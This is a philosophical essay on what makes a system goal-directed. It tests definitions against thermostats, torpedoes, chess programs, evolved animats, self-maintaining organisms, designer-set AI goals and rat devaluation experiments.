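An imaginary torpedo stores the engine sound of one class of ship, compares incoming sounds with this pattern and steers towards any match. The pattern stays the same whatever the torpedo hears. If an engineer replaces it with the sound of another class, the same steering gear turns the torpedo towards that class instead. The rudder moves least when the matching sound is straight ahead. The torpedo meets all four conditions both when it chases a decoy that plays a recording of the ship and when the sea is empty.

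A torpedo in an empty sea raises a difficulty, because it may also stop steering when it detects no sound. Silence would then be another stopping point and would seem to be one of the torpedo's goals. The best answer is that without a matching sound, the stored pattern isn't driving any steering that could stop.

In a chess program, the internal condition that could amount to a goal is the rule for scoring positions, which stays the same whatever is on the board and which the program uses to select moves. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the program searches as before but plays to lose. The rules for how bishops move also stay the same, and changing them alone would also change how the program plays. But the program doesn't measure positions against those rules, and they don't determine when play would end. Under the definition, they are therefore part of the program's knowledge,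 not its goal.

The stopping condition fits a program that plays chess until its record of the board shows checkmate. It doesn't fit a route planner that prefers shorter routes, because no route is short enough to satisfy that preference permanently. Goals of this kind need a weaker condition, which is that the system's state must determine a ranking of its own signals.

### Does the stopping point bring the surroundings back in?

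The stopping condition is meant to identify a goal from the controller alone, whereas control theory uses the whole loop. The controller in the earlier example obeys u = k(r − p), where u is its output, r the setting, p the signal from the sensor and k the gain. The output is zero when p equals r, whatever the room is like, so the equation for the room is unnecessary. The controller that an installer mistakenly wired to an air conditioner therefore keeps its stopping point and its goal of 20 °C. A controller that can heat but not cool stops at every reading of 20 °C or more, so its goal can reasonably be described as "at least 20 °C".

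"The system's own signals" needs to be more precise, however. Suppose the thermostat adds a correction o to the raw reading p before comparing it with the dial. The output becomes

u = k(r − (p + o))

which is zero when p = r − o. With the dial at 20 and a correction of 3, the heating stops at a raw reading of 17. Raising the correction by three degrees has exactly the same effect on the heating as lowering the dial by three, so both seem to fix the stopping point. But the signal that enters the comparison is p + o, and in terms of that signal the heating stops at r whatever the correction is. If the condition refers to the signal that enters the comparison, the dial setting is the goal and the correction belongs with the thermostat's information. The same reading of the condition gives the right answer, 20 °C and not 17 °C, for the thermostat with the faulty sensor.

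A more serious problem is that the definition covers smoke alarms. A smoke alarm compares its reading with a stored threshold, sounds when the reading is higher and stops when the reading falls back. The threshold meets all four conditions. Yet few people would say the alarm has the goal of clearing the air, since its noise doesn't remove the smoke. The difference between the alarm and a thermostat is what the output does outside the device, so you could turn a thermostat into an alarm by connecting it to a bell instead of a boiler.

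*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar device, a robot that fires a laser whenever its camera picks up enough blue. An observer might say that the robot wants to minimise blue, and then add exceptions for holograms and for whatever its visual system represents as blue. The post compares adding these exceptions to overfitting a curve, and argues that the robot isn't maximising or minimising anything. On the four-condition definition, the robot does have a goal, a camera reading below the threshold, but this is uncomfortably close to the amended descriptions that the post rejects.

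One way to exclude the alarm is to require that the activity tends to bring about the stopping point. Minsky does this in *Difference-Engines*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, drawing on the general problem solvers that Allen Newell, C. J. Shaw and Herbert Simon studied in the late 1950s. A difference-engine contains a description of a "desired" situation, and differences between that description and the actual situation arouse its subagents. Each subagent's actions must also tend to reduce the difference that aroused it. A smoke alarm doesn't meet this last requirement. The controller wired to the air conditioner doesn't either, but it would if somebody connected it to a heater, so Minsky's requirement makes having a goal depend on the surroundings.

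*Where do goals come from?* (2014), a paper on how robots could develop their own goals, accepts this dependence. It defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to achieve as a result of its own action. A sunny day is therefore not a goal, because the agent can do nothing to bring it about. The paper concludes that neither the agent nor the environment alone can define a goal. Its definition excludes the smoke alarm, but also any goal that the agent has no means of achieving, and people who pray for rain seem to have such a goal.

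Another way to exclude the alarm is to require the system to predict that an output will lead towards the stopping point, and to choose the output for that reason. A chess program does this when it looks ahead. Unlike Minsky's repair, this definition still wouldn't mention the environment, because the predictions could all be false. But it would rely on knowledge, because a structure that yields such predictions is a world model, which is knowledge. An ordinary thermostat would also no longer have a goal.

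The remaining option is to accept that a smoke alarm has a goal in a very thin sense. Anyone who thinks that a thermostat in a drawer still has the goal of 20 °C already nearly accepts this, because the thermostat's output doesn't warm anything either. They could say that the thermostat, unlike the alarm, was once connected to a heater or that its makers meant it to be. But a definition that relies on these facts is no longer about the thermostat's internal state.

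### Goals as programs

Another candidate for the internal condition is a program. The biologist Ernst Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, called a process "teleonomic" if it owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program. He contrasted such processes with "teleomatic" ones, which reach an end only because of natural laws. A hot piece of iron cools until its heat is gone, and a falling stone stops when it hits the ground, but neither process has a goal.

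A program, in this sense, is something material that exists before the process starts. A migrating bird's goal is therefore already encoded in its program, and is not a future event that pulls the bird south. Mayr distinguished closed programs, whose complete instructions are in an animal's DNA, from open ones, which can take in information during the animal's lifetime. A gosling inherits a program for following a parent, but learns from experience who that parent is. Similarly, the cruise control has a built-in way of regulating speed but gets the target speed from the driver.

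Mayr denied that negative feedback is the essence of goal-seeking. He held that feedback only makes a process more accurate, and that what matters is the mechanism that starts it. His view conflicts with the four conditions, because a program can run without comparing anything. In a music box, for example, the pins on the cylinder persist, they determine the tune and when it ends, and rearranging them gives a different tune. The music box fails only the comparison condition, yet it is hard to believe that such a device is trying to finish the tune.

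His definition of a program is also circular, because it relies on the idea of a goal. He defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process "leading it toward a goal", and adds that the program contains a blueprint of the goal. The stopping condition is an attempt to describe such a blueprint without using the word "goal".

Nagel criticised the program view in his 1977 Dewey Lectures. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes reports that one of Nagel's counterexamples was the knee jerk, which is controlled by a program but lacks the persistence that a goal-directed process needs. Mayr was willing to call some reflexes teleonomic, such as the eyelid's programmed response to an approaching object, but he thought the knee jerk might be an irrelevant by-product of how certain nerves work. Whether the knee jerk meets the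 four conditions depends on its mechanism. If the tap simply triggers a contraction, there is no comparison and no goal. However, physiologists often describe such stretch reflexes as part of a loop that holds a muscle near a set length, and the set length could meet all four conditions.

Nagel also doubted that anyone could separate programmed processes from automatic ones, since radioactive decay is as predictable as anything a program produces. Mayr answered that programs are highly specific and often unique, whereas every lump of uranium decays according to the same laws. If predictability were enough to make something a program, a stone that happens to kill a hiker would have been "programmed" to kill. The redirection condition captures part of this answer, because uranium has no separate state that someone could change to direct the decay towards a different end.

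According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), Nagel's main objection to Mayr's account of goal-directedness was that we cannot observe the genetic program it relies on, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. But he considers Mayr's reliance on genetic programs questionable from a modern perspective.

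Mayr's account leaves it unclear whether machines have goals. A passage of his in *Darwin-L Message Log 1:153* (1993) includes a programmed computer among the "individuals" that can act purposefully. By 1992 he regarded human artefacts as only analogues of goal-directed systems, and wrote that natural selection produces every program that guides teleonomic behaviour. Yet in the same essay he said that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition, and that the programs of biology are strictly equivalent to those of information theory. If origin is irrelevant, a chess program should count as goal-directed.

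### Wants, optimisers and goal-models

As Okasha explains, the philosopher Andrew Woodfield (1976) held that our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve something, and that a broader concept covers any process that comes from an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. His central cases also involve belief, since a person who wants a drink goes to the kitchen only if they believe there is a drink there. That conflicts with the stronger restriction on knowledge. The broader concept might not, but that depends on what "suitably analogous" means. The four conditions are one possible way to define that phrase.

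Nagel objected to Woodfield's account using the example of a tadpole. Its development into a frog seemed to him clearly goal-directed, but whatever represents the frog in the tadpole's genetic material is nothing like a desire or a belief. The four conditions don't require anything like a desire or a belief, but they may not cover the tadpole either. Many small processes in the tadpole correct deviations, but it is much less clear that anything in it compares the growing body with a specification of a frog.

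*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which treats goals as mental representations, also brings in knowledge. It holds that goals control rational behaviour and can combine with one another and with knowledge of the world. Someone can combine the goals of running the Boston marathon and avoiding injury into the goal of finishing uninjured. Evidence that an animal has a goal often comes from experiments that change the value of an outcome. For example, if researchers move the water in a maze and a rat with little training stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing water rather than following a habit. A thermostat's setting has no comparable link to information about outcomes. These experiments are good at telling goals from habits in rats, but they don't establish that whatever fails the test has no goal.

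Cohen and Levesque's 1990 account, summarised in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, requires an agent to keep a goal while pursuing it, and to drop it after achieving it or recognising that it is impossible. The stopping condition is weaker. A thermostat meets it by turning off the heating at 20 °C, but the thermostat keeps its setting afterwards and does not recognise when an open window has made that temperature impossible to reach.

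AI safety researchers have tried to describe the internal condition without starting from human psychology. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. It motivates this definition by analogy with finite automata, which are abstract machines that read symbols one at a time and move between a limited number of states. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same inputs, though the equivalent may need exponentially more states, up to 1,024 to replace ten. We therefore cannot tell whether a machine is nondeterministic from its inputs and outputs alone, because the difference lies in its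 mechanism. Having a goal could also depend on mechanism in this way, so a system with a goal and a giant lookup table could behave identically.

The post lists four properties of such agents. The part that constitutes the goal should be fairly compact, and describing the agent in terms of a goal should help us predict its internal structure. The optimisation process should be able to achieve the goal efficiently and in a broad range of environments. These last two properties concern success in the environment, so the proposal as a whole doesn't avoid reference to the environment. The separation of the goal from the optimisation process does avoid it, and the redirection condition tests for that separation. The post leaves out far-sightedness on the grounds that a far-sighted agent may differ from a short-sighted one by a single number, the rate at which it discounts the future.

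In *On Goal-Models* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He describes these "goal-models" as "local but deep", whereas utility functions are "global but shallow" because they score every possible world on fairly simple features. An architect envisioning a cathedral, for example, has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may have no way to score an inferior cathedral or to choose between different odds of getting two imperfect ones.

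Ngo compares this to a rocket fixed on a target. The rocket keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Following the researcher Abram Demski, he calls this control, as opposed to selection, in which an agent compares whole options. For example, a dancer selects a piece to learn and then controls each movement while performing it. The comparison condition allows for both, so it covers the torpedo as well as the chess program.

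Goal-models fit the four conditions well but don't make the conditions more exact. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and says he doesn't know what a world model is. If a goal-model and a world model are the same type of thing, the goal-model must be a goal because of how the system uses it. The four conditions concern this use, and they allow a goal to be much simpler than a model, such as a number on a dial.

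A reader's comment on the post describes another test case for the conditions. Someone trains a model to predict what happens in recorded games, then has it play the moves it predicts for a player who eventually wins. It plays fairly well with little compute, although it has no utility function and may be unable to output the probability of a win. Having it predict the moves of a player who eventually loses would redirect its play. But it doesn't compare any move or position with the win, and it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to lead to one. On a strict reading of the comparison condition, it has no goal, although it behaves as if it had one.

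### Goals with no separable part

The independence condition seems to require a part that someone could adjust, such as a dial. Some thermostats have no dial, because the manufacturer fixes the cut-off temperature by choosing the metals and the position of a contact. A simple torpedo could turn towards whichever of its two microphones picks up the louder sound, and go straight when the two are equal, without storing zero anywhere as the target difference. Both devices work much like their adjustable counterparts, and it would be odd if adding a dial gave a thermostat its goal.

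The independence condition doesn't have to exclude the thermostat and the torpedo. It requires that the state can vary independently of the input, and it is enough that someone could alter the state by rebuilding the device. An engineer could bend the thermostat's contact, or shift the steering linkage so that the torpedo goes straight when its left microphone picks up slightly more sound. This looser reading still excludes the marble, because the bowl's shape already met the independence condition and failed on comparison.

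A harder case is a robot that leaves a maze by following a list of rules, one for each of forty junctions. It reaches the exit from anywhere, but it has no map and no record of where the exit is. *Goal directedness*, on LessWrong, calls this implicit goal-directedness, where an agent learns a policy that steers its environment towards certain states without any explicit internal representation of a goal, as simple reinforcement learning agents may do.

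A programmer can send a robot that has a map and a stored exit to a different exit by changing one entry. For the robot with the list, if the maze has no loops, the programmer must change only the rules at the junctions between the old exit and the new one, but must change all of them. If there are fifteen such junctions, fifteen rules have to change together, so no single rule in the list meets the redirection condition. Changing only one of them will usually trap the robot between two neighbouring junctions, each of which sends it to the other.

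This robot probably has no goal, as the definition implies, since the list records habits that happen to suit one exit. A critic could object that the whole list is a state, and that changing all of it does redirect the robot. But by that standard any mechanism would have a goal if replacing it changed where it ended up. It is better to treat separability as a matter of degree, according to how much has to change to redirect the system. That fits the requirement in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* that a goal be compact, though nobody has said how compact it must be.

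A state spread over thousands of units in a neural network can still count as one state if someone can change it as a whole without changing the others. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this general kind, which use interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, take the more radical view that goals are transient attractors rather than stored parts. These attractors are patterns that an organism's sensing and moving settle towards for a while before other patterns replace them. A goal in this sense has to account for how an activity begins, adjusts and ends. Rajcic and Søgaard likewise suggest that researchers should question the assumption that internal goals cause observed behaviour.

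If this account is right, the four conditions describe the wrong sort of thing, at least in animals. But an attractor in a loop of sensing and moving normally depends on the surroundings, because they help determine what an animal senses after it moves. One could consider only the attractors in the brain. However, the marble also settles into an attractor, so one would still need a way to distinguish the brain's attractors from the bottom of a bowl.

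## Does having a goal require a particular organisation of the whole system?

Suppose someone swallows a tiny thermostat set to 20 °C. The person now contains a setting that meets all four conditions of the definition reconstructed earlier, but nobody would say that the person now has the goal of being at 20 °C. We could reasonably reply that the goal belongs to the thermostat and not to the person, but this assumes that we can tell where one system ends and another begins, which the four conditions don't help us do.

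Some researchers think that a system has a goal only if the whole system is organised in a way that makes the goal its own, and that a goal-like state in one part is never enough. They disagree about what this organisation is. One proposal is that the parts must all act on one another, and another is that the system must keep itself in existence.

### Two animats with the same score

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, defended the first proposal by comparing "animats", simple artificial organisms evolved in a computer. Each animat lives in a grid of 16 by 36 units. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat can move one unit sideways at each step. It has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its sensors register only whether a block is overhead, at any height, so it needs some memory to work out the block's size and direction.

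Each animat has a small control network with up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. Every element is either on or off and follows fixed logical rules. The first generation had no connections. Animats that correctly caught or avoided more blocks left more descendants, with random mutations to their wiring and rules. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 ended with animats that made no mistakes.

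In seven of these 13 populations, the successful networks were feedforward, meaning signals run only from the sensors towards the motors. In the other six, they contained loops. Albantakis compared one network of each kind. In the one with loops, two hidden elements send signals to each other. Both animats had perfect scores, and she describes the networks as functioning very similarly.

An observer could say of either animat that it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. This predicts its behaviour perfectly, but it is also the rule that the experimenter used to select the animats, so it may not describe anything inside them. Albantakis first considers whether they represent their surroundings. One measure of this is

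R = H(E : M | S)

which is the information that the internal states M share with the environment E beyond what the sensors S currently supply. A camera scores zero because it only copies what is in front of it. In a similar task, even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. She rejects such measures as a test for goals, because an observer chooses which features of the environment to look for, and the animat may make no use of the information that the observer finds.

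She therefore turns to measures that refer only to how the elements act on one another. Let m be the current state of some element or group of elements, and z a state of the whole system. The cause information of m is the difference between two probability distributions over the system's previous states, one that takes m into account and one that treats every state as equally likely:

ci(m<sub>t</sub>) = D( p(z<sub>t−1</sub> | m<sub>t</sub>), p(z<sub>t−1</sub>) )

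An element that switches on only when both its inputs were on has four possible combinations of input states. Only one of them could have turned it on, while any of the other three could have left it off, so its "on" state narrows down the past much more. Effect information similarly measures how much the current state narrows down the next one.

### Integration as a boundary

These measures belong to integrated information theory, which neuroscientists developed as a theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how far a system's effects on itself exceed those of its parts taken separately. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) explains how to calculate it. You choose a set of elements and hold everything outside it fixed in its current state. You then work out the cause and effect information of each element, and of each combination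 of elements that does more together than its members do separately. Next, you divide the set in two in every possible way. Φ is the smallest amount of information lost by any of these divisions. Among overlapping sets, only the one with the highest Φ counts as an entity.

A feedforward network always has a Φ of zero. Its signals never travel from later elements back to earlier ones, so a cut that blocks only backward signals changes nothing. In the network with loops, the two hidden elements constrain each other and together have a Φ above zero. Albantakis gives no exact value for it, and her argument depends only on its being above zero. She concludes that the two hidden elements, without the sensors and motors, form a causally autonomous entity. The feedforward network is just "a cascade of switches", and any boundary around some of its elements would be arbitrary.

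She does not conclude that the integrated animat has a goal. Its two hidden elements form at most three mechanisms (each element alone and the pair), which could at best distinguish something like "same" from "different". In her view, integration is necessary for a system to have goals of its own but far from sufficient, because such goals also require an enormous number of mechanisms.

Nonzero integrated information (Φ) is a very demanding requirement for having a goal. Inside a thermostat, signals run from the dial and the sensor to the switch and never back. The only loop passes through the room, so a thermostat would have no goal, whether or not it is installed. Many AI systems would also fail the requirement. A typical language model computes each word in a single pass from input to output, so Φ is zero for each pass if we treat its artificial neurons as the elements.

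Integration can depend on the environment, because the calculation holds the sensors fixed in their current state. This is a problem for a definition that needs a purely internal condition. For example, suppose two elements copy each other when a sensor is on and switch off when it is off. Each constrains the other while the sensor is on, so Φ is positive, but neither affects the other while it is off, so Φ is zero. If a block passing overhead turns the sensor on, the entity exists only while the block is there. A goal that depended on the entity would also come and go, even though the wiring stayed the same.

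### If integrated information theory is wrong

The theory is controversial, but some of Albantakis's argument doesn't depend on it. The elements influence each other in only one of the two networks, whether or not we accept Φ. We need the theory to get from this mutual influence to a single entity with its own point of view. Without that step, we could draw the boundary around an animat in a more ordinary way, by pointing out that its sensors, hidden elements and motors move around the grid together.

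The choice of scale also depends on integrated information theory. Albantakis and colleagues took an animat with three interconnected hidden elements that made the right decision for 97.7% of blocks. They then specified how each hidden element and motor could be built from 10 to 17 simpler logic gates, making a network of 72 gates that behaves identically. Most of the wiring inside each group of gates is feedforward. Φ was higher for the few large elements than for the many small ones, so according to the theory, the entity exists at the larger scale. Someone who rejects the theory needs another reason to prefer one description of the device over the other.

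Albantakis also demands more than a definition of goal-directedness needs. She asks whether goals are meaningful for the system itself, and writes of the causal structure needed to "experience goals". A thermostat's setting means nothing to the thermostat, but the setting could still be a goal unless having a goal requires experience, and she gives no separate argument for that in the study.

### Unrolling the loop

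Anyone can replace a network that contains loops with a feedforward one, provided that it only has to run for a fixed number of steps. Let h be the state of the integrated animat's two hidden elements and s the reading from its sensors. The state at each step depends on the previous state and the current reading:

h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>)

Blocks fall one unit per step, so each takes at most 36 steps. The pair of hidden elements can be replaced by 36 copies in a row. The first copy computes h<sub>1</sub> from the starting state and the first reading, the second computes h<sub>2</sub> from h<sub>1</sub> and the second reading, and so on. A marker signal travels down the row and determines which copy controls the motors at each step. The new network has 72 hidden elements instead of two, plus a few for the marker, but it produces exactly the same movements as the original.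 No signal returns to a copy it has left, so Φ is zero.

Albantakis accepts that a feedforward network with enough elements and updates could in principle perform any task, but replies that integrated networks perform the same tasks with fewer elements and connections. In a harder version of the task, where animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, evolution produced more integrated networks. The efficiency of integrated networks explains why organisms with limited resources tend to contain loops, but not why a system that achieves the same result with more elements and connections should lack a goal.

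The unrolled network shows that a system can have the features that the four conditions describe without being integrated. Suppose one element in a looped network stored a target, and the other elements compared their signals with it. In the unrolled version, each copy would pass the target to the next, and changing it at the start would redirect everything that followed. The network would keep a state that works like a goal, even though it had lost its integration. This doesn't refute her view, since two systems can behave identically and still differ in whether they have a goal.

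A loop can hold information for as long as the network runs, whereas the unrolled network runs out of copies after 36 steps. This advantage matters for goals because a system that keeps a goal indefinitely needs some way of storing it. A loop is one way, and a thermostat's dial, which friction holds in place, is another.

### Goals as self-maintenance

On organisational accounts, a system's unity lies in the way it keeps itself going. These accounts start from an objection to cybernetics that the philosopher Hans Jonas made in 1953. He argued that feedback devices serve purposes but have none of their own. A thermostat keeps a room warm for the people in it, but the warmth does not help keep the thermostat in existence.

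In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) revises an account of this kind that he and Matteo Mossio published in 2017. The account relies on the idea of a constraint, a structure that makes a process possible or channels it, and that the process does not alter while it runs. A pipe constrains a flow of water, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction. The constraints in a living cell wear out, and the cell has to replace them. Mossio and Bich say that a system has "closure of constraints" if each constraint depends on another in the system to produce or maintain it, and that other constraint depends directly or indirectly on the first. Such a system's activity helps to maintain the conditions of its own existence, and maintaining them is its goal.

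This excludes the marble in the bowl, because its resting place is an effect of the bowl's shape and does nothing to maintain the bowl or the marble. Artefacts such as thermostats have purposes only for their designers and users.

Bich now thinks the original account was too permissive. A thin layer of water heated from below organises itself into regular rolling currents. On some interpretations, these currents constrain the molecules that make them up, and so help to maintain themselves. The account also couldn't distinguish doing well from doing badly, since a system either maintained itself or ceased to exist. He therefore adds regulation as a requirement. For example, a cell turns glucose into ATP, the molecule that supplies its energy, only when its ATP is low. It has special constraints, such as enzymes that switch other enzymes on or off, which respond to conditions inside and outside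 the cell. The rolling currents have at most one constraint and nothing that could regulate it, so they have no goals. Bich leaves open whether an ecosystem could qualify.

Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea of self-maintenance from metabolism to behaviour. On their account, a web of habits maintains itself, and each habit grows stronger with use. A single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a web of habits that depend on one another has conditions for its own survival. Its highest goal is to keep itself going, and more specific goals are means to that. For example, someone at a party who can't find ginger ale in the fridge tries a shop and then a café. If every option fails, they give up on ginger ale and look for another way to meet the higher goal it was meant to serve.

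This structure answers an objection to treating goals simply as attractors. If a system's goal were whatever state it ended up in, it could never fail to reach its goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, similarly define goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organisation to preserve, recover or produce the conditions it needs to survive. They also propose ways to measure this organisation. One index covers the parts that connect what a system senses to what it does, weighted by how much each matters to the system's survival. A part counts only if processes inside the system produce or maintain it and if disturbing it disrupts that connection. A thermostat with a factory-made sensor and switch scores 0 however well it works, while a cell that makes all its own receptors could score 1. So far,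 López-Díaz and Gershenson offer only expectations about how real systems would score.

### Can a system maintain itself without surroundings?

Closure concerns relations among a system's own parts, but all three accounts apply to systems that depend on things outside them. A cell cannot rebuild its enzymes without food, and López-Díaz and Gershenson include exchange of matter and energy in their definition of autonomy. For Barandiaran and Rama, the surroundings help sustain the web of habits, as when someone arranges a kitchen to support the way they cook.

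A defender could say that a system has closure if its parts would maintain one another given suitable supplies. A frozen embryo might then keep its goals even though all its processes have stopped. This definition satisfies the weaker restriction on mentioning the environment but not the stronger one, because "suitable supplies" are imagined surroundings. Without them, nothing distinguishes an arrangement of molecules that would rebuild itself from one that would fall apart.

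Bich's revision also makes it harder to leave knowledge out of the definition. The original account required only that the parts produce one another, which seems to need no information. The revised account excludes the rolling currents by requiring parts that respond to conditions, which is a simple form of sensing.

No AI system in use today seems to meet these conditions. López-Díaz and Gershenson write that current systems can acquire impressive skills without producing or maintaining the parts through which their successes would matter to them. They don't rule out artificial systems that produce and maintain such parts. The closest candidates they discuss are made of chemicals or living cells, such as self-reproducing synthetic vesicles and "xenobots", small robots built from living tissue. They regard even these as test cases, not established agents.

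A program could play chess for prize money and use the winnings to rent the computers it runs on. Winning would then help keep the program running, but the company that owns the computers would still make and repair them. Whether the program maintains itself depends on how much outside help self-maintenance allows. Living things also need a great deal of help, since an infant cannot feed itself and many parasites cannot live without a host.

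If we count this program as maintaining itself, its goal of winning would depend on the prize money. But if a sponsor offered to pay for the computers whatever the results, winning would no longer contribute to the program's survival. The program would still choose its moves exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that it would have lost its goal of winning. People also pursue goals that have nothing to do with their survival, or that endanger it. Barandiaran and Rama can explain some of these pursuits as helping to maintain a person's web of habits, even at some risk to the body. But someone who gives up their life for a stranger maintains neither their habits nor their body. Self-maintenance may plausibly explain why anything matters to an organism, but it is too narrow to be a requirement for every goal.

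### Goals that designers set

Another way to deny that an AI system's goals are its own is to point out that people put them there. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa gives the example of software that monitors a user's mental health, learns to recognise warning signs that nobody programmed in, and decides when to suggest a helpline. Popa is willing to attribute a minimal kind of agency to such software because it behaves as if it were following a goal. But she holds that the goal, improving the user's well-being, belongs to the people who designed and approved the software. An AI system may set goals for itself, but on her view these are only sub-goals that serve the ones its designers chose. Animals are different because their goals of survival and reproduction come from biology and not from anyone's plan.

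Popa's main concern is responsibility. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns its behaviour, nobody can be held responsible for the harm it does. She replies that this gap in responsibility appears only if we ignore the human goals behind the machine. If a robot toy learns to race around a flat and injures a child, its designers should have made sure that entertaining the child didn't conflict with safety.

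She may be right about responsibility, but that doesn't settle who has the goal. If someone trains a dog to attack burglars and it bites a visitor, the owner is responsible, but the dog was still trying to bite. Sub-goals are also a problem for her view. Suppose the monitoring software starts asking about sleep because the answers improve its predictions, and no designer thought of this. If finding out about the user's sleep is a sub-goal, it must belong to something, and the software is the only candidate.

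The more general reply is that where a goal came from doesn't determine whether a system has it now. Children get many of their goals from parents and teachers, but the goals are still theirs. Popa could answer that with machines the question is whose goal it is. But "whose" would then describe the machine's history, and the machine's internal state governs what it does in the same way whatever that history was.

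Popa and the organisational theorists agree that today's AI systems lack goals of their own, but they would disagree about artificial life. Suppose chemists build a cell that feeds, repairs and regulates itself. Bich bases goals on a system's current organisation, not its history, so the cell would have goals as much as any bacterium does. Popa considers synthetic organisms that can reproduce, and holds that the overall goals of the research project would still explain their behaviour. Bich's answer is better here. The project explains why the cell exists, but the cell would go on feeding even if the chemists abandoned the project.

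Part of the dispute arises because people conflate having a goal with being autonomous. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats these as separate dimensions of agency, alongside the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can have more of one and less of another. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also recommends treating agency as a set of dimensions, each of which may be more or less developed.

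Separating autonomy from goal-directedness makes it easier to say what each of these accounts gets right. Integration, self-maintenance and freedom from a designer's control are all plausible kinds of autonomy. A chess program can lack all three and still contain a rule for scoring positions that directs its play towards winning. A system can also be autonomous without having any particular goal, as the integrated animat is if Albantakis is right about it.

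Some philosophers prefer a threshold that a system must pass to be an agent at all. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes one under which an agent's history, repertoire of actions and environment always influence its goals. An internal definition of goals can accept this, because something can influence a goal without being part of what the goal is. For example, where people grow up influences their accent, but they still have that accent just after they move away.

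## Can a system have a goal without knowing anything?

Knowledge helps a system reach its goals, but it is less clear that a system must know anything to have a goal. The answer may depend on the kind of knowledge. A definition could require only sensing (signals that carry information about the surroundings), or it could require a world model. Woodfield's account of wanting requires beliefs about what actions bring about. An even stricter definition would require the system to be aware of its own goal. A thermostat senses the temperature but meets none of the other requirements.

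### A thermostat with a broken sensor

Suppose the wire between a thermostat and its sensor breaks, and the thermostat registers the broken circuit as extreme cold. The heating then runs until someone switches it off. But the thermostat is still set to 20 °C, and the part that compares readings with that setting still works. Once someone repairs the wire, the room settles near 20 °C again without anyone touching the dial. So the thermostat apparently kept its goal even while it had no means of achieving it.

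The definition reconstructed earlier says that some part of the system compares signals with the goal state. In this case no signal arrives from the sensor, so the definition needs a small change. It should be enough that the setting and the signal line both lead to the comparing part, whatever the line carries. A dial unscrewed and left on a shelf doesn't meet this condition, because nothing there could compare a signal with it. Under the revised definition, a system can have a goal without receiving any information, as long as it has a part set up to receive it. This satisfies even the stronger restriction on knowledge, which rules out requiring sensor readings.

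### Knowing what an action does

Animal psychologists have a well-developed definition that requires knowledge. *GOALIATH*, a psychological theory of goal-directed behaviour, explains that Heyes and Dickinson proposed that an action is goal-directed if it meets two criteria. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how the behaviour is related to its outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that the agent wants that outcome. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* has almost the same requirements. The argument for the belief criterion is that it is hard to see how an action could be directed at its consequences if the animal doesn't know what the action leads to.

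One test for this knowledge is contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then start delivering the food whether or not it presses. The animal presses less, which suggests that it had been tracking the connection between pressing and food.

Another test, outcome devaluation, measures whether an animal stops working for something it no longer values. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of pressing. They then used lithium chloride injections, which made the rats ill, to give the experimental group an aversion to the lever's food and the control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats could press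 the lever again, it delivered nothing. The experimental group pressed less than the control group, both in an experiment where the two foods had come on separate days and in one where they had alternated within each session.

The lever no longer delivered food, so the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to rely on what they had learned about the lever before the aversion. Both groups developed aversions, which later tests confirmed were about equally strong, so the illness alone can't explain the result. The natural explanation is that the rats remembered which food the lever produced and combined this with their new dislike of it.

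Researchers still use devaluation, though not always with illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to drink their fill of either the flavour they had worked for or a different one. Mice with limited training then pressed the lever less if they had drunk the flavour they had worked for. When an animal keeps pressing regardless, researchers call this a habit, and long training often produces one. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats passed the devaluation test after 16 training sessions and failed it after 31, as expected, but other rats also failed it after only two or eight sessions. Failing the test therefore doesn't always mean that a habit has replaced an earlier goal-directed action.

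A thermostat meets something like the desire criterion but not the belief criterion, so its switching is not a goal-directed action on the psychologists' definition. Turning its dial from 20 to 10 °C is roughly equivalent to devaluing a warm room, and the heating goes off at once, without the thermostat needing any new experience of warm rooms. The equivalence is only rough because the rats combined two things they had learned, whereas the thermostat has learned nothing. But if someone disconnects the boiler, the thermostat in a cold room keeps signalling for heat indefinitely, although its switching no longer has any effect. It has no information about the connection between switching and warmth.

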